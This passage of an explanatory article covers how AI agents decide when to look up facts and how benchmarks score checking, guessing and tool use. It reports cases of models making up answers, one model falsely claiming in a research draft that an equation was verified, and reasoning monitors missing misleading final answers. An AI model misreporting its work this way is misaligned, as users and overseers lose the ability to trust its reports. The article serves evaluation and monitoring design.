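According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized the format over admitting that it couldn't see the chart. If so, the developer's format caused part of the problem. If a program asks an agent for a port number and accepts only an integer, the agent has no valid way to report that the file was missing. It can break the format or make up a number, and the program will probably treat only the first as an error. Developers can avoid this by allowing a value such as "not found" or adding a separate field for the number's source. But GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time when the format was lenient, so a better format would solve only part of the problem.

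The rise on coding tasks was less serious than it looks. In some tasks, the request didn't match the project, and GPT-5.2 tried to build the missing software from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign", since the model was not claiming success without trying.

A more serious case comes from OpenAI, which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model knew that it hadn't. When somebody challenged this, the model found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of calculating it from the integral.

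That script would have been convincing in a log because it ran and its output matched the paper. But it couldn't have revealed an error, because it would have printed the same number whether the equation was right or wrong. A reader who wants to know whether an agent has checked something should ask what the agent would have seen if the claim were false. If the port were 9090 instead of 8080, opening the configuration file would show 9090, but a script written to print "port 8080 confirmed" would still print that.

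OpenAI published this case as one of three examples of misbehaviour it found while monitoring employees' use of the model. The case shows that a recent model can do this, but not how often it does. Replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations suggest some improvement overall. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would claim unfinished work was done about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

These claims can be hard to catch by reading a model's reasoning. In tests with unreliable tools, OpenAI gave a monitoring model only the reasoning and asked it to identify runs in which the final answer misled the user. The monitor missed more of GPT-5.6 Sol's misleading answers than of GPT-5.5's. In the missed cases OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools weren't working but often treated the failure as temporary or planned to tell the user. Only the final answer presented the unverified work as complete.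 GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had gone through. A monitor that compares the final answer with the log of tool calls doesn't depend on the model revealing this in its reasoning.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests. The first used coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, including reports of checks that the model hadn't made. The second took away the search tool and measured how often the model failed to mention this in its answer. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed four times as often as Astra on the first test and ten times as often on the second. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception, so the rates should be lower in those products. The tests also differ from Transluce's, so their results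 can't be used to calculate how much models have improved since o3.

### What Anthropic tells developers

Anthropic's advice to developers also provides evidence about deployed models. It describes problems noticeable enough to need a workaround, but seldom gives their frequency.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's main problem with lookups is that it makes too few at low effort. Developers use the effort setting, which has five levels from "low" to "max", to trade quality against time and expense. At "low", Fable 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor, Fable 5, to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. The setting therefore acts somewhat like a call penalty, but developers apply it after training and may not realise that it affects lookups.

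Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 at low effort often competes with its smaller models on cost per task while scoring higher, and recommends including it in comparisons. A developer who compares them only on tasks that need no current information will see the savings but won't learn that low effort can lead to out-of-date answers.

Anthropic suggests two remedies. The first is to raise the effort only for the affected turns. The second is to instruct the model to search for any name that it doesn't confidently recognise, or that comes from a fast-moving field such as AI models or developer tools. At least one query must include the name exactly as the user wrote it. Otherwise the model may "correct" an unfamiliar product name to an older one it recognises, then find plenty of good information about the wrong product.

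The instruction also includes the line "familiarity is not a reason to skip the search", because partial knowledge makes an outdated answer sound authoritative. It works well against mistakes like the one in the port example, where the model's fluent answer comes from similar cases.

Models can also check too much. In its advice on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that the model verifies too much when told to verify, just as old instructions to use a tool "if in doubt" now cause too many calls. An instruction written for a model that checked too little can cause excessive checking in one that already checks without being told. Developers therefore have to retest these instructions with each new model, and sometimes delete them.

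Some unnecessary tool calls have nothing to do with uncertainty. If an application hides tool output, Fable 5.1 may run commands to "show" the user results that never appear on the screen. Someone counting tool calls might mistake these commands for excessive checking. Anthropic advises developers to tell the model what the user can see.

The model can also make necessary lookups wastefully. In coding work, Fable 5.1 sometimes requests independent files one at a time instead of all together, and it has to process the whole conversation again on each turn. At Fable 5.1's discounted price of $0.25 per million tokens for cached text, processing a 100,000-token conversation costs 2.5 cents, so rereading it for ten separate requests would cost 25 cents, compared with 2.5 cents for one combined request. Anthropic addresses this with a one-sentence reminder to request together everything that doesn't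 depend on another result, which lowers the cost per lookup without reducing how much the agent checks.

### When a rule relies on the model's confidence

Anthropic's instruction never to speculate about unopened code includes the exception "unless you are certain", so an agent that is certain the port is 8080 can comply without opening the file.

There is a case for some exceptions to a rule that an agent must check a fact before stating it. Without them, the agent might reread a file it wrote a minute earlier, or search the project before explaining what a standard Python function does. But the agent's certainty is a poor way to identify these cases. "Unless you have read or written this file in the current session" would cover the first, and an exception for the language's documented behaviour would cover the second. Somebody else could check afterwards whether either exception applied.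 The first would need a limit if other people were editing the same files.

A rule for children's medicine doses can require the agent to read the label before it gives a dose, however confident it is. The same medicine may come in several strengths, so an agent that knows the drug's usual dose can still be wrong about a particular bottle. The rule depends on the kind of fact and the harm an error could do, both of which the developer knows in advance. Anthropic's instruction about unfamiliar names partly follows this approach. It relies on the model's confidence for most names, but in fast-moving fields it requires a search even for names the model recognises.

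Anthropic's rule for agents that handle payments or customer records is that they may report a check only if a tool result showed it. The agent may still guess, but it can't present the guess as a check. Anyone with the log can test whether the agent followed this rule, which they couldn't do for a rule with the condition "unless you are certain".

This rule would have prohibited o3's story about the laptop, since o3 had no tool results. It might not have prohibited the verified equation, because that script did produce a matching number. To cover such cases, it would have to require a result that could have come out differently if the claim were false. The rule also doesn't require the agent to check anything, so an agent that states a customer's balance from memory, without mentioning a check, has obeyed it. For important facts, developers need one rule that requires the lookup and another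 that governs how the agent reports it.

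## How to test whether an agent checks when it should

Developers who give an agent rules about lookups need to test whether it makes the right ones. Counting how many questions with known answers the agent gets right leaves out much of what they need to know.

### A test with 100 tasks

A test could give the agent 100 projects and ask which port a service uses in each. In 60 projects, the configuration file gives the usual 8080. In 20, the test's designer has changed the port to something else. In the other 20, the file's contents are already in the conversation. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and opening the file always shows the right port.

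An agent that never opens a file, and answers 8080 unless it can see a different port, scores 80. It would score 95 if the designer had changed only five ports, so its score depends heavily on how many the designer changes. An agent that always opens the file and one that opens it only when the port isn't in view both score 100, so you can't tell them apart by accuracy.

Deducting points for each lookup separates an agent that always looks things up from one that does so only when necessary. With a deduction of 0.1 points per lookup, the first scores 90 and the second scores 92. But the ranking then depends on the size of the deduction and on whether a wrong answer loses points.

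| Scoring | Never looks | Always looks | Looks only when the port is not in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 per lookup | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| 0.22 per lookup | 80 | 78 | 82.4 |
| 0.3 per lookup | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.3 per lookup, −1 per wrong answer | 60 | 70 | 76 |

If each lookup subtracts c points and each wrong answer subtracts w, the agent that never looks anything up scores 80 − 20w and the selective agent scores 100 − 80c. The selective agent scores higher when c is below 0.25 × (1 + w). The 0.25 is the share of hidden ports that differ from 8080, so a lookup raises the chance of being right by the same amount.

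The choice of charge can therefore decide which agent scores higher, so the designer should base it on real costs. If a lookup costs one cent and an error costs $20, the charge should be 0.0005, and the selective agent would score only a hundredth of a point higher than the one that always looks. That small gap is fair because rereading a small file does hardly any harm.

### Sorting tasks by what they need

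Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, sorted tasks in a similar way, but with many kinds of tool. Their test has 310 tasks that need outside tools, 398 that need none and 368 that mix the two. A mixed task might ask for the capital of France, which a model should know, and today's weather there, which it can't know. (When2Tool's easy, medium and hard tasks serve a similar purpose.)

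The researchers gave each task to 18 models in two ways. In one, the model only had to mark which of the available tools the task required. In a separate run, it did the task, and the researchers recorded which tools it called. The score is the number of tools in both the model's set and the required set, divided by the number in either. Any shortfall from 1 splits exactly into underuse, for required tools the model left out, and overuse, for tools it added. If a task needs no tools, a single call brings the score to 0.

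| Model | Underuse on tasks needing tools | Tasks needing no tools: called one anyway | Tasks needing no tools: passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 41.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 67.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 3.7% | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 42.7% | 54.5% | 90.5% |

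Of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out the fewest required tools and GPT-5 made the fewest unneeded calls. If the test had included only one kind of task, one of them would have ranked first without its main weakness showing. The pass rate doesn't show unneeded calls either, since Qwen3-Max passed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools but called a tool on 81% of them.

In the first set of answers, GPT-5 correctly marked every tool as unnecessary on 94% of the tasks that needed none, but it did only 59% of those tasks without a tool. So it often made calls that it had judged unnecessary.

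Some of the labels are doubtful, though. Seven of the models passed about 60% of the tasks that supposedly needed no tools, and called a tool on 41% to 68% of them. The other eleven passed 83% to 96% and called a tool on 54% to 86%. Models that called tools more often tended to pass more often. GPT-4.1, which graded the results, may have been more likely to pass answers supported by a tool result. But the tools may also have helped, in which case some calls counted as overuse were useful.

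Many of the required tools are also for taking actions rather than looking up facts. A tool counts as necessary if it changes something, for example by sending an email or rebooting a server, and an agent that leaves out such a call has failed to act rather than failed to check.

### Questions that no search can answer

A test should also include questions for which searching is useless. Half of the 1,188 questions in Xie and colleagues' study of over-searching have no proper answer. Some ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, some assume something false, such as that tigers lay eggs, and some leave out information needed to answer them. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject, so that a model couldn't easily tell the two groups apart by style.

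They report accuracy on each half separately, counting an abstention as correct on an unanswerable question. They also combine accuracy with cost in a measure called tokens per correctness:

Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

The score for each question measures how much the model writes, reads and searches, and lower is better. Reading a token counts a quarter as much as writing one, and a search counts as 500 written tokens. Across nine models, search doubled the average score from 382 to 765, while average accuracy over both halves rose from 55% to 58%.

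Counting each search as 500 tokens seems to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues derive that figure from prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million written tokens, but at those prices a search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens. A response with one search, 200 tokens written and 1,000 read would then count as about 8,800 tokens instead of 950.

A larger problem is that this measure penalizes a wrong answer only by the tokens spent on it. In the port test, if an answer takes 100 tokens and a lookup takes 500, the agent that never looks uses 125 tokens per correct answer, the selective agent uses 500, and the one that always looks uses 600. The agent that never looks therefore ranks first, despite its 20 wrong answers. Similarly, the study's lowest figure, 133, came from the small model Hermes3-3B without search, which got 35% of the answerable questions right.

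The measure is more useful for comparing agents that are about equally accurate, or one agent under different search limits. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 57.4% accuracy with no searches to 60.9% with a limit of three. Raising the limit to nineteen didn't improve accuracy further, but it nearly doubled the tokens per correct answer, from 4,661 to 9,120.

Results also depend on the test conditions. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with noisy web text, six models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct answer. Telling the models they could abstain raised correct abstentions from 50% to 60% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions. A fair comparison between agents therefore needs the same search engine, instructions and preceding conversation.

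### Making guesses unprofitable

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing raises its expected score if a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still score points when a search finds nothing.

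Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above the target. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

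In the port test, 8080 is right for 75% of the hidden ports. At a target of 0.75, an agent that guesses all 80 gains 60 points and loses 60, for a net of zero, the same as abstaining. At 0.9, the wrong guesses lose 180 points, bringing its total score to −100, compared with 20 for an agent that abstains on every hidden port. The agent that opens the file when necessary still scores 92 with the 0.1 charge.

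The scoring rule needs a small extension for agents that can look. A lookup that always finds the answer earns 1 − c, and answering from memory earns 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − t), which is the expression above in another form. Looking is better when:

p < 1 − c × (1 − t)

With a deduction of 0.1 points per lookup, the agent should look up the answer if it is less than 90% sure under ordinary scoring, less than 97.5% sure at a target of 0.75, and less than 99% sure at a target of 0.9. Abstaining is never the best choice here, because a successful lookup scores above zero if the deduction is less than a point.

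Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because no single model can be best under an unknown penalty unless it is always right. The higher the penalty, the more it favors cautious models over bold ones. Stating the target in the prompt also lets a tester run the same questions at several targets and see whether the model answers fewer of them as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark. A developer testing an agent for one job can often estimate that harm.

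### How often models guess when they cannot look

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, already reports guessing separately from accuracy. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions, which the model must answer without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm reports guessing as a "hallucination rate", which is how often the model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

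*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2026, put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy, because a model can get a low rate by abstaining on almost everything. On an earlier Artificial Analysis results page, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

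A test without tools also can't show whether a model would look a fact up if it could. GPT-6.2 Astra might search for most of the facts it guesses at on this test. Gemini 4 Argon might say "I don't know which port it uses" even when it could read the configuration file with one tool call. That would be a poor answer from an agent, but it would earn credit for restraint on this kind of test. And because all the questions concern facts that training could have covered, the rates are weak evidence of how a model treats environment state.

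### Deciding which lookups were needed

Li and colleagues labelled each task once, for all 18 models, as needing a tool or not. They acknowledge that these labels will go out of date as newer models learn to do more without tools. Testers using an old label would then count a sensible decision to skip a tool as an error. They can find out which tasks each model needs a tool for by running it repeatedly without tools, but they have to do this again for every release.

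Planted facts avoid much of this work, because a model can't have learned a port number that the designer picked at random after training ended. The designer has to pick new numbers for each run, though, because a published test may end up in the training data of later models.

Lucky guesses are harder to deal with, because in 60 of the 80 projects with hidden ports, an agent that guesses 8080 gets the same mark as one that opened the file. The designer can expose guessing by making two copies of each project that look identical until the agent opens the file. Only one copy uses 8080, and the agent gets credit only if it is right about both, so an agent that always guesses 8080 scores zero on the hidden ports.

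Whether a lookup was missed or unneeded depends on what the agent knew beforehand, and a tester who judges by the outcome instead gets very different counts. For the agent that always looks, that tester would count 80 of the 100 lookups as unneeded, because 60 confirmed the usual port and 20 repeated what was already in view. Only those last 20 were unneeded given what the agent knew. For the agent that never looks, the same tester would count 20 missed lookups, because 20 answers were wrong. The agent actually missed 80, since every hidden port had a one-in-four chance of being unusual and a lookup carried a penalty of only 0.1.

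Xie and colleagues also tried a hindsight measure. For each correct response, they cut the model's series of searches short and found the fewest that still led to a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough, about 70% more than needed. But the measure counts a search as wasted if it confirmed what the model would have guessed. It also leaves out wrong answers, where most missed searches would be, which is partly why Xie and colleagues don't use it as their main measure.

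Judging the agent's decision by what it could see beforehand is fairer to the agent and gives the developer better guidance about what to change. It can also expose a flaw in the test. An agent that opened the file only in the 20 projects with changed ports would score 98, but it should have no way to identify those projects before opening the file. A score well above 92 would suggest that something else in those projects reveals the change.

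The paired projects also show whether an agent uses what it reads. If it opens the file in both projects but says 8080 each time, its answer didn't depend on the file's contents.

### When the tools or the grader are wrong

A test of checking also assumes that lookups return accurate information. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 tools in four benchmarks where agents change things as well as read them. They compared each tool's description with what its code does, and confirmed seven faults in the tools and one in a benchmark's grading.

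In MedAgentBench, agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the program replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully". No record changes, because the benchmark contains no code to change one. The MedAgentBench paper explains this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

The grader then uses the success message as its evidence. The benchmark has 150 tasks that involve changing a record, and the grader never reads the record back for any of them. The published success rates for these tasks range from 0% to 71% across 12 models. They measure how often a model sent the right request, but not whether it would notice that a request had failed.

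This setup can penalize an agent for checking. Requests to read a record do work, so an agent that rereads the record after trying to change it will find its entry missing. It might then resend the request or tell the user that the change failed. Either response would be reasonable in a hospital, but here it gains nothing and may make the agent fail the task. An agent that accepts the message and moves on avoids this risk.

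In AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something don't behave as described. One of them cancels calendar events, but the cancelled events still appear in listings that should leave them out. An agent that cancels an event and then lists the calendar to check will conclude that the cancellation failed.

A fault in tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, could reward an agent for skipping a check. One tool adds mobile data and, according to the tool's description, works only on active phone lines, but the code that enforces this is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 sequences of actions that add data to a suspended line and then reactivate it. The grader gave all of them full marks, but failed them all after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line, so the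 fault may rarely affect real scores.

Such faults distort a test of checking more than an ordinary test, because an agent that never checks never encounters them. The audit may also have missed some, since the researchers' automated checker missed most of the faults they planted. A tool that passed may therefore still be faulty. The researchers advise benchmark maintainers to grade changes from the stored records, to audit the tools as well as the tasks, and to disclose simplifications where the agent will read them.

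Graders can also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One task asked about the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery information. An agent that checked and honestly reported that the information was missing would still have failed. In WorkArena, where a program checks the stored records and fields, none of the 24 verdicts they reviewed was wrong. This small sample supports the advice to grade from stored records. They reviewed only failures, so they couldn't measure how often benchmarks pass bad work.

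### A specification

A developer could turn the port example into a test with 600 projects. The first 400 form 200 pairs. The two projects in each pair are identical until the agent opens the configuration file, which contains port 8080 in one project and a random port in the other. In another 100 projects, the file's contents are already in the conversation. In the last 100, the file is missing or the agent lacks permission to read it, so the agent should try to read it and then say that it couldn't.

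Half of the tasks in each group should ask for the port directly. The rest should ask for something else that involves it, such as a monitoring script. Each task should start in a fresh session. The number of projects matters because a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way with 20 projects, and by about 7 with 200.

The log should hold every tool call with its arguments and full result, and the agent's final message. It should also record the prompt, the tool descriptions and the effort setting, since an agent may look up less at low effort. The test program should read the true port from the disk before and after each task, without using the agent's tools.

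The developer should estimate how much time and how many tokens a lookup will take in the agent's actual job, and how much harm a wrong port would cause the user, then state both estimates in the prompt. At least one version of the test should make the lookup take a lot of time or tokens, for example by replacing the file with a test run that takes forty minutes. An agent that behaves the same way in this version and in one with a quick lookup is ignoring the estimates.

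The report should give these rates separately:

| Rate | Projects counted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lookups | Port hidden, file readable | Stated or used a port without opening the file |
| Unneeded lookups | Port already in view | Opened the file again |
| Ignored lookups | Unusual port, file opened | Gave a port that differs from the file |
| Invented answers | File missing or unreadable | Gave a port as fact |
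| False reports of checking | All | Said it had checked when no tool result shows it |

The first two definitions apply when lookups are cheap. If a lookup costs more than it is worth, opening the file to find a hidden port counts as unneeded, and skipping it is correct. An answer such as "probably 8080, but I haven't checked" should be counted separately, although it is still a missed lookup when reading the file costs a cent.

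Averaging the rates of missed and unneeded lookups would hide large differences between agents. An agent that never looks has a missed rate of 100% and an unneeded rate of 0%, one that always looks has the reverse, and one that looks at random half the time has 50% for both, so all three average 50%. Separate rates also let a developer adjust for how often real projects use an unusual port, which is probably less than half the time.

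Before testing a model, the developer should run three short scripts through the cheap version of the test. One script never opens the file, one always opens it, and one opens it only when the port isn't in view. The third script should have no missed or unneeded lookups and give the right port for every readable file. If it doesn't, the developer should repair the tools or the grader before blaming any agent.
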